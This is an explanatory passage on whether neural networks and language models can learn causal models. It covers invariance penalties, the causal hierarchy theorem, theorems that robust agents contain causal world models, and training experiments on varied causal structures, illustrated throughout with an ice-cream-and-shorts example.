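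The same approach would work on the ice cream data. Suppose a model sees the clothing of 20 passers-by, and ten of them are in shorts. This is nearly 200 times as likely in the sunny town as in the cloudy one, so the model can output 0.74 for the next person in shorts. A language model usually has far more context, such as a place name or the style of a document, so the averaging problem is much less serious for it than for a model that sees each person in isolation.

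Identifying the town improves the model's prediction but doesn't answer the causal question. In the sunny town, 0.74 is still wrong for a giveaway, where the correct figure is 0.50. A giveaway can also make the model infer the wrong town. If a seller in the cloudy town gives everybody shorts, the input shows 20 people in shorts, so the model infers the sunny town and outputs 0.74, when the true figure is 0.26.

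The causal confusion argument leads to a related answer. A model can represent many possible hidden variables, but it can't identify which are real without environment labels or data from interventions. A critic had pointed out that Gregor Mendel discovered the hidden factors of heredity without being able to see or change them. The argument's proponents replied that Mendel needed interventions to discover them; he did indeed choose which pea plants to cross.

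Another reply, based on simplicity, is that models compress their data better as they grow, and a few causes compress better than the many unrelated correlations they produce. The argument's proponents don't dismiss this idea, but they call it speculative.

We can check it on the ice cream data by counting the numbers each account needs. If clothing affects purchases directly, each town needs three numbers: the share of people in shorts and the purchase rates with and without shorts. If a hidden weather variable drives both, four numbers describe how people react to weather in every town, and each town adds only its own chance of sun. For one town, the clothing account is simpler, with three numbers against five. For three towns, the clothing account needs nine numbers and the weather account seven, and for 100 towns they need 300 and 104.

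Variety in the data therefore favours the causal account, provided the model can tell the towns apart and people react to weather in the same way everywhere. A shorter description is a reason to prefer the weather account but doesn't prove it, since by the hierarchy theorem other SCMs still fit the same records.

### Environment labels and invariance penalties

If each example is labeled with its environment, training can look for relationships that stay the same in all environments. In the sun, people buy ice cream with probability 0.8 in both towns, but the probability for people in shorts changes from 0.74 in one town to 0.50 in the other. A causal mechanism should stay the same unless someone interferes with it, so a change suggests that the relationship isn't the direct causal one.

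*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) turned this idea into a training objective for neural networks. It splits a network into a feature extractor and a classifier that uses the features. The same classifier must be the best possible one for those features in every environment. Among networks that meet this condition, training looks for the one with the lowest total loss. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in the practical version the loss includes a penalty that grows when a small change to the classifier would improve it in some environment.

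Risk extrapolation instead penalises differences in loss between environments. The variant that worked best minimises

R₁ + … + Rₘ + β × Var(R₁, …, Rₘ),

where Rᵢ is the average loss in environment i and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at zero, only the total loss matters, as in empirical risk minimisation.

The standard test for both methods uses coloured digits, which a network must sort into low (0–4) and high (5–9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape is right at most 75% of the time. Green digits have an 80% chance of being labelled high in one training environment and a 90% chance in the other, and red digits have the same chances of being labelled low. In the test environment, green digits have only a 10% chance of being labelled high.

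If the loss is the share of wrong answers, the colour rule has losses of 0.2 and 0.1 in the two environments, which add up to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule has a loss of 0.25 in both, for a total of 0.5 and a variance of zero. Empirical risk minimisation therefore selects the colour rule. Risk extrapolation adds β times the variance to the total loss, so it selects the shape rule if β is above 80. It does so despite the shape rule's higher training loss, so here even a perfect search for the lowest ordinary loss would end at the shortcut.

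In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, networks trained by empirical risk minimisation scored 17.1% in the test environment. Risk extrapolation raised this to 68.7% and invariant risk minimisation to 66.9%, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw the digits in grey. But some of these results depended on settings tuned on the test data, which a developer wouldn't have for an unknown environment. The three methods scored 52.0%, 52.1% and 51.8% on the coloured digits in DomainBed, a test suite designed for stricter comparisons, when settings were chosen using only data from the training environments. They also performed about equally on three sets of ordinary images.

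Later comparisons have mostly been similar. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no existing proposal convincingly beat empirical risk minimisation, and then presented their own. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods only matched empirical risk minimisation on Wilds, a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts. The paper's own method, which is based on causal relations, did better on almost all the datasets.

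There are theoretical reasons for these weak results. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical form of the method can miss the stable relationship even on very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than empirical risk minimisation. Risk extrapolation provably finds the causal mechanism, but only under strong conditions. The data must include all the direct causes of the outcome, the environments must differ through interventions on the inputs, and the outcome must be equally predictable for every input. For linear models, the proof uses three different interventions on each input variable, so 20 variables would need 60 interventions.

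The ice cream data fail the first condition if nobody records the weather. Then no rule based on clothing is stable, and neither is the overall purchase rate, which is 0.50 in one town and 0.26 in the other. An invariance penalty can help a network choose among the recorded variables, but it can't replace a missing one. Stable relationships may also be non-causal. The risk extrapolation paper distinguishes good prediction in new environments from causal inference and says that choosing interventions requires a causal model.

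For language models, researchers also face the problem of deciding what counts as an environment. According to *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026), researchers designed the earlier methods mainly for images and tables and had not adapted them to text generation. The paper proposes a version for training language models to reason.

### Can fine-tuning correct the confusion?

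After training a model to predict a fixed collection of text, developers also train it on human preferences, checked answers and the results of its own actions. Critics of the causal confusion argument therefore expect a model to make causal mistakes early in this later training and then learn to avoid them. Pretrained networks often already contain the reliable feature, and retraining only the last layer can be enough to make them use it.

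The proponents regard this as the most important and most uncertain point in the debate. They worry that continued training on new data, with the same objective, would replace old correlations with new ones. In the ice cream example, more training in the cloudy town would change the model's output for people in shorts from 0.68 to 0.50. The prediction would be better, but the model would be no closer to learning what effect shorts have.

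The new data need to include the effects of actions. If the model can hand out shorts at random and see what people buy, the purchase rate among those who receive them directly estimates P(ice cream | do(shorts)). No amount of passive fine-tuning provides this direct estimate. The model still has to use the results correctly, and rewarding only right answers doesn't require sound reasoning. Some experiments are also too slow, expensive or dangerous to run, and the proponents point out that one bad action could do serious damage before the model learned from it.

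### Learning causes from text

For language models, the most important reply is that text contains much more than passive records. It also describes experiments and their results, explains mechanisms and teaches the difference between correlation and causation. A sentence such as "patients randomly assigned to the drug recovered faster" reports an intervention, so a model trained on it has information from the second level of the hierarchy. People also learn most of their causal knowledge from books rather than from their own trials.

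Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem and formalize it by defining a meta SCM as one whose ordinary observations answer intervention queries about another SCM. For example, a person could learn that altitude affects temperature by reading an encyclopedia, or infer it from measurements at many places, given suitable assumptions. The encyclopedia sentence is an observation in a language model's training data, but its content is a causal fact. Text also contains false causal claims, and the model has no measurements to check them against.

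Zečević and colleagues' strongest claim is that language models "cannot be causal" and only recite facts from their training text. Their formal conjecture adds that when a model answers correctly, giving the fact minimises the training error. Proving this would mean identifying the process that put causal facts into the text, showing that those facts are the answers with the lowest training error, and showing that models do give them. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps practically infeasible, so they tested only the third, on GPT-4 and several older models.

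The results fit a weaker claim better. The models often failed to reproduce known causal graphs, which suggests that they recited unreliably. But GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". No encyclopedia contains causal facts about these things, so GPT-4 must have applied some general rule to the statements in the question. Six questions are few, and the rule is simple, but the strongest form of the conjecture is incompatible with any such success.

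Evidence that a model has learned to recite causal facts doesn't show that it can't learn to infer them. The hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out either, because it concerns what follows from a given kind of data, and text includes other kinds. Zečević and colleagues excluded models trained to reason inductively from their analysis, and current reasoning models come closer to that description than any model they tested.

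Proponents of the causal confusion argument accept that models will probably learn to imitate human discussions of causality, and that this requires some causal reasoning. They doubt that the ability will be robust, or that a model will use what it has read about causes in its own internal predictions. A model could explain confounding perfectly and still output 0.74 when it has to decide whether to hand out shorts. Yu and Zhou's results with placeholder names give some support to the doubt about robustness, at least for the fairly small models they tested.

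### Which kinds of causal reasoning does the limit affect?

The hierarchy theorem does not limit a network's ability to compute an answer from a stated causal model. The question supplies the graph and the probabilities, which determine the correct answer, so training examples can distinguish the right procedure from a shortcut. If a network fails at this task, the cause is something else, such as too few layers or training that ended at the wrong weights.

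A model can recall only the causal facts that people have discovered and written down. Those people ran the experiments or made the assumptions, so the model inherits their results along with any mistakes.

The limit applies fully to inferring a causal model from data. If the data are passive and the assumptions don't identify the effect, even a perfect reasoner could only report the range from 0.37 to 0.87 and say what further data would narrow it. Experiments can determine the effects of interventions, and a model may be able to learn from passive data how to choose experiments. But many counterfactuals would remain undetermined even with experiments.

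## Must a system that adapts to many changes have learned a causal model?

Observational data rarely determine the effects of interventions, so a system trained only on such data may have no way to learn a causal model. We can also ask what a system must have learned if it already makes good decisions when its surroundings change.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, published in 1970, shows that some optimal regulator responds in a fixed way to each state of the system. People often take it to mean that good control requires a model, but Richens and Everitt point out that it proves much less, since such a regulator might always do the same thing. They proved a stronger result about agents (systems that choose actions to achieve something), which holds whatever the agent's training or architecture.

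### The decision task

In their setting, an agent makes a single decision. Chance variables describe its environment and influence one another according to a causal graph. The utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is, given the decision and some of the chance variables. A policy is a rule that gives a decision for every possible observation. An agent's regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus the expected utility of the agent's own policy.

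Suppose an ice cream seller has to scoop each ice cream before the customer arrives, without seeing the weather. She makes €3 if the customer wants it and loses €2 if not. If the customer wants it with probability p, scooping earns 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 euros on average, so she should scoop whenever p is above 0.4. In the original town, where p is 0.5, scooping earns 50 cents on average, so a seller who never scooped would have a regret of 50 cents.

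Richens and Everitt model distribution shifts as local interventions, which change a variable without regard to the others. Examples are fixing its value, adding a constant to it, or swapping "yes" and "no". They avoid more complicated changes because these can presuppose part of the causal graph. For instance, making the weather depend on people's clothing would create a causal loop if clothing already depends on the weather. They also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another otherwise. The agent is told which shift has occurred and must choose a policy without practice under the new conditions.

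### Reading a probability from a decision

The proof shows how to reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. In an example with an ice cream seller, the two chance variables are the weather and whether a customer wants an ice cream. A researcher knows the seller's profits and losses but not the probabilities. The researcher tells the seller about various shifts and observes only whether she scoops an ice cream.

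If the sun is certain to shine, the seller scoops, because a customer wants ice cream with probability 0.8. If a rival is giving away free ice cream, nobody wants hers and she doesn't scoop. Now the researcher mixes the two, with certain sun at probability q and the rival otherwise. The chance of a sale is 0.8q, so she should scoop only if q is above 0.5. The researcher sees her decision flip at q = 0.5, where the chance of a sale must be exactly 0.4, and solves

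p × 0.5 = 0.4, so p = 0.8.

The same method works for other changes. If the seller would not scoop under the change alone, the researcher mixes it with a shift in which everybody wants an ice cream.

| Change, with probability q | Otherwise | Decision flips at q | Inferred chance that a customer wants ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain sun | Nobody wants one | 0.50 | 0.4 / 0.50 = 0.8 |
| Certain cloud | Everybody wants one | 0.75 | (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2 |
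| None | Nobody wants one | 0.80 | 0.4 / 0.80 = 0.5 |
| Free shorts for everybody | Nobody wants one | 0.80 | 0.4 / 0.80 = 0.5 |

The first two rows differ, so the weather affects demand. The third row gives the chance of sun, s, because 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.5 only if s is 0.5. The last row matches the third, so shorts have no effect. The researcher has recovered the causal model from a single yes-or-no decision, although neither of them saw the weather.

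A seller's choices would show if she relied on the correlation between shorts and ice cream. She would estimate a 0.74 chance of selling to somebody in free shorts, so in the last row she would start scooping at q = 0.54. The true chance of a sale at that point is only 0.27, and each scoop would lose about 65 cents on average.

With more variables, the researcher works backwards from the utility, first finding its direct causes, then the causes of those, and so on. To check whether one variable directly causes another, the researcher fixes all the other variables and changes the suspected cause.

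### The three theorems

The first theorem of Richens and Everitt states that, in almost all environments, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and probabilities of every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. Decisions under shifts therefore carry far more causal information than passive observations.

The second theorem allows for imperfect agents. If regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow at most in proportion to it. Suppose the seller's regret is never more than 10 cents. Under the mixture with certain sun, her decision could flip anywhere between q = 0.475 and q = 0.525, so the researcher's estimate would be between 0.76 and 0.84 instead of exactly 0.8. Allowing 20 cents roughly doubles the possible error. The method can also miss weak causes. If music raised demand from 0.50 to 0.51, a seller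 with a regret of up to 10 cents wouldn't need to know about it. But the method never adds an arrow that isn't in the true graph.

Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. When the regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method still found the right direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the agent doesn't have to be close to perfect, at least in very small environments.

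The third theorem proves the converse, that a causal model is sufficient for this kind of robustness. Anyone with the model can calculate the best policy after any such shift, and a slightly inaccurate model leads to only slightly worse decisions. The calculation also works for a different utility that depends on the same variables. For example, the seller could use her model to decide how many sun hats to stock if she knew how hat sales depended on the weather.

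### What the assumptions exclude

The theorems assume that the agent's decision does not affect any chance variable that matters for the utility. This assumption fits a classifier, whose labels don't normally change the thing it labels, but not a robot or a self-driving car. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, including settings with several agents. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), assumes optimal policies and prior knowledge of which variables the decision directly affects. Its algorithm recovers the causes and probabilities of only the variables that the decision does not directly affect.

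Another assumption is that no single policy is best under all conditions. If unsold ice cream cost nothing, the seller could always scoop without knowing anything about the weather. Many real tasks may be partly like this, and robustness on such tasks is weak evidence of causal knowledge.

The phrase "almost all environments" excludes only finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might change how unpredictable demand is without changing average demand. If the utility depended only on the average, the variable could never be inferred from the best decision. Such an environment has zero probability of being drawn at random, so this is the least restrictive of the assumptions.

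The required set of shifts is a much more serious restriction. The agent has to do well under interventions on every variable, including ones it can't observe. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions (leave it alone, set it to "yes", set it to "no", or swap the two), so 20 such variables allow more than a trillion combinations, not counting mixtures. No one has shown that a real system can handle anything like this range. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't establish how much.

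The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one. Any agent that does well without this information could also receive it and ignore it, so the theorem applies to that agent too. The AI Alignment Forum essay *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents learn of changes through their senses, which are part of the same world. It also questions whether hiding some of the agent's inputs, which the proof sometimes requires, counts as a local intervention.

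The argument from Richens and Everitt is logically sound, but it may apply to very few agents. A seller who sees nothing can't adapt to a change unless somebody tells her about it. A seller who infers the weather from people's clothing will get it wrong if a rival hands out shorts. A language model's prompt can describe a change, which is closer to the theorem's setting, but only if somebody has noticed the change.

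*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adopts this assumption and also defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) relaxes it by studying agents that observe only their own history, so anything they know about the current conditions has to be in their memory.

### Many goals in one environment

Training a system on varied tasks often means changing its goals but not how its world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for this case. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model here is an estimate of these probabilities. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, and its failure rate δ limits how far its chance of reaching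 each goal can fall below the best possible chance. With a δ of 0.1, its chance is at least 90% of the best possible.

The proof again relies on finding the point at which a choice flips. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts. A researcher gives it an either-or goal: in 100 pushes, the door must open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of the two. An optimal robot chooses "more than r" for every r up to 69 and "at most r" from 70 onwards, so the researcher can infer from its choices that the probability is about 0.7.

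For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimated probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with goals of up to 101 steps, this gives an error of at most 0.07 if δ is 0.1 and 0.09 if δ is 0.5. With 10,001 steps and a δ of 0.5, the limit falls to 0.009. An agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals doesn't need one. Richens and colleagues proved that the behaviour of such an agent places no limits on what the transition probabilities could be.

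They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

Later papers weakened the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe and to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaced the limit on the worst failure with a limit on average regret over a set of test goals, which is closer to what training measures. But the error bound never falls below the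 average regret, however long the goals are.

A world model of this kind contains less causal knowledge than the one in the earlier theorems. It covers the effects of the agent's own actions, which are interventions, but not necessarily how the parts of a state affect each other. For example, if each state records both the weather and what people are wearing, an agent can plan perfectly from the probabilities of moving between states, without knowing whether the weather causes the clothing or the other way round. It would need to know this only if something else, such as a clothing giveaway, changed what people wore. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

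Neither kind of success requires the agent to know the answers to counterfactual queries. Nayebi proved that even perfect knowledge of the effects of actions doesn't generally determine those answers. For example, the seller's probabilities are 0.8 in the sun and 0.2 under cloud. Among people who bought ice cream in the sun, the share who would also have bought it under cloud could then be anything from 0 to 25%. The seller's best decisions are the same whatever the share is, so we can't infer it from them.

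### A model in the behaviour or in the network?

All of these results concern behaviour. They show that someone could reconstruct a causal model by asking the agent enough questions, not that the agent stores one as a separate part or consults it when making decisions. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* therefore calls the term "world model" misleading. It compares the result with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if maximising a utility function, even if they have no such function in mind. Richens and colleagues likewise state that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

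For example, the seller could have a card listing the flip points 0.50, 0.75 and 0.80 and the shifts they apply to. She would make every decision in the table correctly, and the researcher would recover the same causal model from her decisions. But she would be looking up answers rather than following causes to their effects. The theorems therefore show that a robust agent has causal information, but not that it reasons causally.

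Another reason to doubt that a robust network would work like the card is that a causal model has a much shorter description. A table for 20 yes-or-no variables would need more than a trillion rows. If each variable has at most two direct causes, the causal model needs at most 80 probabilities, plus a short procedure for using them. But training doesn't always find a procedure that has a short description. Forward chaining has one, and BERT failed to learn it. So showing how a particular network gets its answers requires evidence from inside the network.

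### From success to training

The theorems assume an agent that already succeeds, so they can't show that gradient descent will produce one. Richens and Everitt make this point themselves, writing that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the model may not be identifiable from the training data.

The theorems are more useful for showing when training can't succeed. If robustness requires a causal model and the data don't determine one, no training method can guarantee robustness from those data alone. Suppose a classifier is trained on records of a disease and a symptom, but neither the records nor its assumptions indicate which causes the other. However large the network is, it isn't guaranteed to make good decisions after every shift. Unlabelled data from the new conditions can help. If an intervention makes the disease rarer and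 the symptom becomes rarer too, the disease is probably the cause.

Even when the data determine the causal model, a low training loss does not satisfy the theorems' assumptions. BERT had a low average loss on the logic puzzles but failed on puzzles from another generator, so a theorem of this kind would not have applied to it. Nayebi's use of average regret brings the assumption closer to a low training loss, but only if the average is over goals that test each transition.

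The theorems support a limited version of the claim that varied tasks push a system towards causal reasoning. Any shortcut causes regret under some possible shift, so variety that includes such a shift creates pressure to replace the shortcut. The kind of variety matters because, as Nayebi notes, no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

Suppose we train the seller in 1,000 towns that differ only in how often the sun shines. She knows how often that is in each town, and this time she can see what customers are wearing before she scoops. She could make the best possible decision in every town and still treat shorts as a sign of sun when somebody is giving them away. In the cloudy town, where the sun shines a tenth of the time, she would put the chance of a sale to a person in free shorts at 0.50 and scoop. The true chance is 0.26, so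 she would lose 70 cents on average each time. Training her in more towns that differ only in sunshine would not reveal the mistake, but training her in one with a giveaway could.

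## Does more varied training produce causal reasoning?

Several research groups have run experiments that bear on whether the right kind of variety in training makes a network reason causally. They either changed how varied the causal structures in the training data were or trained a network on some structures and tested it on others. The structures were mostly small and artificial, so the researchers knew the right answers.

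### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether an agent can learn to find causes just by imitating somebody else's experiments. Their agent was a transformer. Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E, with new edge strengths and noise levels. For the first five steps, the agent could set variables to 4 or −4 and see how the others changed. It then had to maximize a variable that the researchers named.

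The training data were records of an expert program that set each variable once, worked out the graph and then took the best action. The agent trained passively, learning to predict the expert's actions and taking none of its own until the test. The data included the expert's interventions, so the limits on what observational data can identify did not apply.

In the training graphs, D never caused E, directly or indirectly, although a confounder could make the two correlate. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D. The agent had a separate input and separate actions for each variable, so its design didn't make it treat D like the others, yet it still earned close to the highest possible reward.

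Some simpler rules also earn a lot of reward on this task, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with four of them. Two rules used only correlations between the variables. Another repeated whichever experiment had given the named variable its highest value. The last repeated the experiment that had changed the named variable most, but reversed the sign of the intervention if the variable had fallen.

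The last two rules can fail. In these graphs, a variable's value is the sum of the influences on it, except that a negative sum is divided by five. Suppose there is no noise, and B affects E with a strength of 1.5 while C affects it with a strength of 0.5. The agent tries B = −4, which gives a sum of −6 and so an E of −1.2, and C = 4, which gives an E of 2. Both rules then choose C = 4, because that experiment produced both the highest value and the largest change. But the best action is B = 4, which gives an E of 6. To find it, the agent needs some knowledge of how B affects E, beyond the raw results.

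The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of the four rules. This is good evidence that it had learned more than a simple heuristic, although the researchers could only rule out the heuristics they thought of.

Lampinen and colleagues also replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing, so the agent saw samples from each graph but could not set any variable before it had to act. It did much worse, even on graphs like those in training, though better than an agent that saw no samples. Varied training had taught the experimenting agent a way of finding causes, but that method depended on experimental data about each new graph.

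### Fewer structures, weaker generalisation

The main experiment used 1,277 different graph structures for training. Lampinen and colleagues repeated it with 428 and 195 structures and kept the test graphs the same. With 428, the agent still generalised somewhat, but less well. With 195, it did poorly on the test graphs and showed signs of overfitting to the training graphs as training continued. The agent never saw the same episode twice in the main setup, so the problem was too little variety in the structures, not too little data.

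However, the researchers reduced the number of structures by forbidding more causal links, so the smaller sets also differed more from the test. D could affect three other variables in the largest set, two in the middle one and only A in the smallest. An agent that has rarely seen D affect anything may find it harder to learn that D can affect E. The experiment therefore shows that generalisation depends on which structures the training data contain, but it does not separate the effect of the number of structures from the effect of which links they contain. Removing structures at random would separate these effects.

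The agent handled some other changes. It still earned over 75% of the best possible reward when it trained only on graphs with linear effects and was tested on graphs with nonlinear ones. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had not seen in training.

### What explanations added

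A further experiment shows that explanations can teach an agent which feature to use, even without more varied examples. The agent had to pick the object that differed from the others. In training, that object always differed in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't indicate which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict sentences that explained each choice by the object's shape. When the test separated the three features, those agents tended to choose by shape, and agents that had learned explanations about texture chose by texture.

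Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example games in which the player changed an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which of these properties earned a reward. Only two of the three properties ever earned the reward in the examples, and the model then had to play a game in which the third did. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers picked the best of ten possible prompts for each condition, so this shows what the model could do under favourable conditions.

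The model also did worse when the player in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as the answer was clear. Stopping early was the more sensible strategy, but it left fewer failed experiments to learn from. If texture was the missing feature, the examples never showed the player testing it, and the model's performance on texture fell drastically.

### Chains of causes in text

Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, studied a different ability, answering questions from a stated causal graph. They trained a transformer with 67 million weights on about 175,000 short texts such as "A causes B. B causes C. Does A cause C?" The texts were meant to teach transitivity, the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. All of them described chains of three to six variables with short, arbitrary names.

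One training set contained only plain chains, in which every link points forwards. Another had 132,000 plain chains and 42,000 chains in which each link had a 50% chance of pointing backwards, as in A → B ← C. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks that used rotary position encoding, one of several ways to represent word order. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test graphs | Variables | Trained on plain chains | Trained on plain and flipped chains |
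|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chains | 7 | 96 | 99 |
| Plain chains | 15 | 79 | 78 |
| Chains with flipped links | 7 | 65 | 97 |
| Chains with flipped links | 15 | 55 | 71 |
| Fully reversed chains | 6 | 20 | 98 |
| Branching graphs | 5 | 72 | 88 |
| Branching graphs | 12 | 62 | 68 |

Models trained only on plain chains could handle longer plain chains but not graphs with a different shape. Adding flipped chains to the training data helped a lot with flipped and reversed chains. It also helped with branching graphs, where a variable can have several causes and several effects, but the advantage shrank from 16 percentage points with five variables to 6 with twelve.

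The 20% on reversed chains is far below chance, so the network trained on plain chains must have been using a rule that is systematically wrong there. It probably relied on the order in which the text mentions the variables. In a plain chain, causes are always mentioned before their effects, so a network can answer correctly at any length by saying "yes" if the question's first variable was mentioned first and "no" otherwise. A reversed chain starts "B causes A. C causes B." With six variables, it has 15 pairs, and only in the pair A and B is the cause mentioned first. If the questions cover all pairs equally, this rule would score about 7% with six variables and 33% with three. A network without position encoding scored 13% and 41%, and the one in the table scored 20% and 59%.

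This suggests that success on longer plain chains is weak evidence of causal reasoning, since a shortcut also solves them. Flipped chains make the shortcut fail during training, which is the kind of variety needed according to the theory in the previous section. Random flipping also produces some fully reversed chains, so the 98% is partly due to practice on them. The flipped chains of 7 to 15 variables and the branching graphs are better tests.

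### When added variety did not help

Training on flipped chains lowered accuracy in some networks. In networks without position encoding, accuracy on plain chains of 15 variables fell from 87% to 66%. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that too much flipping can hinder learning because it shortens the causal paths in the training data. In a chain of six variables with randomly directed links, for example, all five links point the same way only 1 time in 16. But if the network trained on plain chains relied on the order in which variables were mentioned, part of the drop may come from losing a shortcut that worked on that test.

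Training on varied structures also did not make the networks robust to changes in wording. The training texts used names of one to three characters. When tested on plain chains of three variables with names of eight to ten characters, the network that did best in the table scored 51%, no better than guessing. The architecture mattered more here than the variety of graphs. A network trained on the same texts without position encoding scored 100%, although its score fell to 69% with nine variables.

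Larger graphs were harder for every network. Since all the training sets had the same range of graph sizes, these experiments don't show whether a wider range would have helped.

### From short chains to a language model

Vashishtha and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion weights, on texts of the same kind and tested it on two existing benchmarks. On Corr2Cause, the test with stated correlations, fine-tuning on transitivity raised the model's F1 score from 0.18 to 0.37, above GPT-4's 0.29. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases it finds.

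This gain is real but small. Accuracy rose from 67% to 70%, and only 28% of the fine-tuned model's "yes" answers were correct. Based on the published figures, "yes" is the right answer to about 15% of the questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 0.27, and one that always answered "no" would be about 85% accurate.

Fine-tuning on d-separation, a rule for telling from a graph which variables are independent once others are known, raised F1 on Corr2Cause only to 0.20. This is a little surprising, because the task requires a model to connect independence with causal graphs. Training on a relevant rule does not guarantee that a model will use it in a larger task.

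The other benchmark, CLEAR, contains questions about d-separation itself. Fine-tuning on that rule raised the model's accuracy from 60% to 70% on yes-or-no questions and from 33% to 50% on multiple-choice questions, although the fine-tuning used only yes-or-no questions. The scores are consistent with a test of only 30 questions of each type. If so, a gain of 10 percentage points is three more correct answers.

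### Training on simulated causal worlds

Other researchers have trained networks on much more varied data, with a new SCM for almost every training step. A prior-data fitted network takes a whole dataset as its input and answers a question about it in one pass, without changing its weights. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained such a network to estimate the effects of interventions from passive records. They repeated four steps for millions of SCMs:

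1. Draw an SCM at random and use it to generate a table of passive records.
2. Intervene on the treatment in the same SCM and generate the outcomes.
3. Give the network the records, the treatment and a person's characteristics before treatment, and have it output a probability for each possible outcome.
4. Adjust the weights to make the true outcome more probable.

The loss for each outcome is

−log q(y | do(t), x, D),

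where q is the network's probability, y the outcome, t the treatment, x the person's characteristics and D the table of records. The network never sees the causal graph. It has only 7.3 million weights, and training took 48 hours on a single graphics card.

Robertson and colleagues tested the network on six types of causal graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each. A version trained to estimate treatment effects was significantly more accurate than standard estimators and about as accurate as a method that used the true graph. It also did better than the standard methods on two real datasets, for which the researchers simulated the effects of interventions from widely accepted graphs.

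A control experiment helps explain this success. The researchers trained another network on the same variety of SCMs but had it predict ordinary outcomes instead of outcomes under intervention. It was much less accurate at predicting the effects of interventions. So training on millions of causal structures was not enough, and the network also needed training questions whose answers depended on whether a variable was observed or set by intervention.

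### The simulated worlds act as assumptions

The causal hierarchy theorem still applies to a network trained on simulated worlds. Suppose the network sees only records of shorts and ice cream. P(ice cream | do(shorts)) could be 0.74, if shorts cause purchases, or 0.50, if the sun drives both. If the training worlds that fit the records are split evenly between the two types, the network minimizes its average loss by outputting 0.62. If nine in ten are of the second type, the best output is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.74, or about 0.52. More records would not change either number. The answer depends on the prior, which is the mixture of training worlds the developer chose.

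A good network would at least be uncertain in such cases. On simulated data, Robertson and colleagues found that their network was, and that its uncertainty about graphs with a hidden confounder was about right. But they acknowledge that performance on real data depends on how well the prior captures real causal relationships.

*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower prior. Every training world satisfied ignorability, meaning that the records include enough about each person to account for any confounding, and that everyone had some chance of each treatment. Across 310 tasks from three standard collections, the network had the best average rank of the methods compared, without any tuning for individual tasks.

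They also proved that, as the number of records grows, the ideal estimate under a prior converges to the truth for almost every world drawn from that prior if and only if the records identify the effect in almost all of those worlds. Developers should therefore first exclude worlds where the effect is not identifiable, then make the prior as broad as possible. Adding the excluded worlds would make the training data more varied but remove this guarantee. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) notes that earlier theory on causal networks of this kind proves at best such convergence, and does not establish how the errors behave as the number of records grows.

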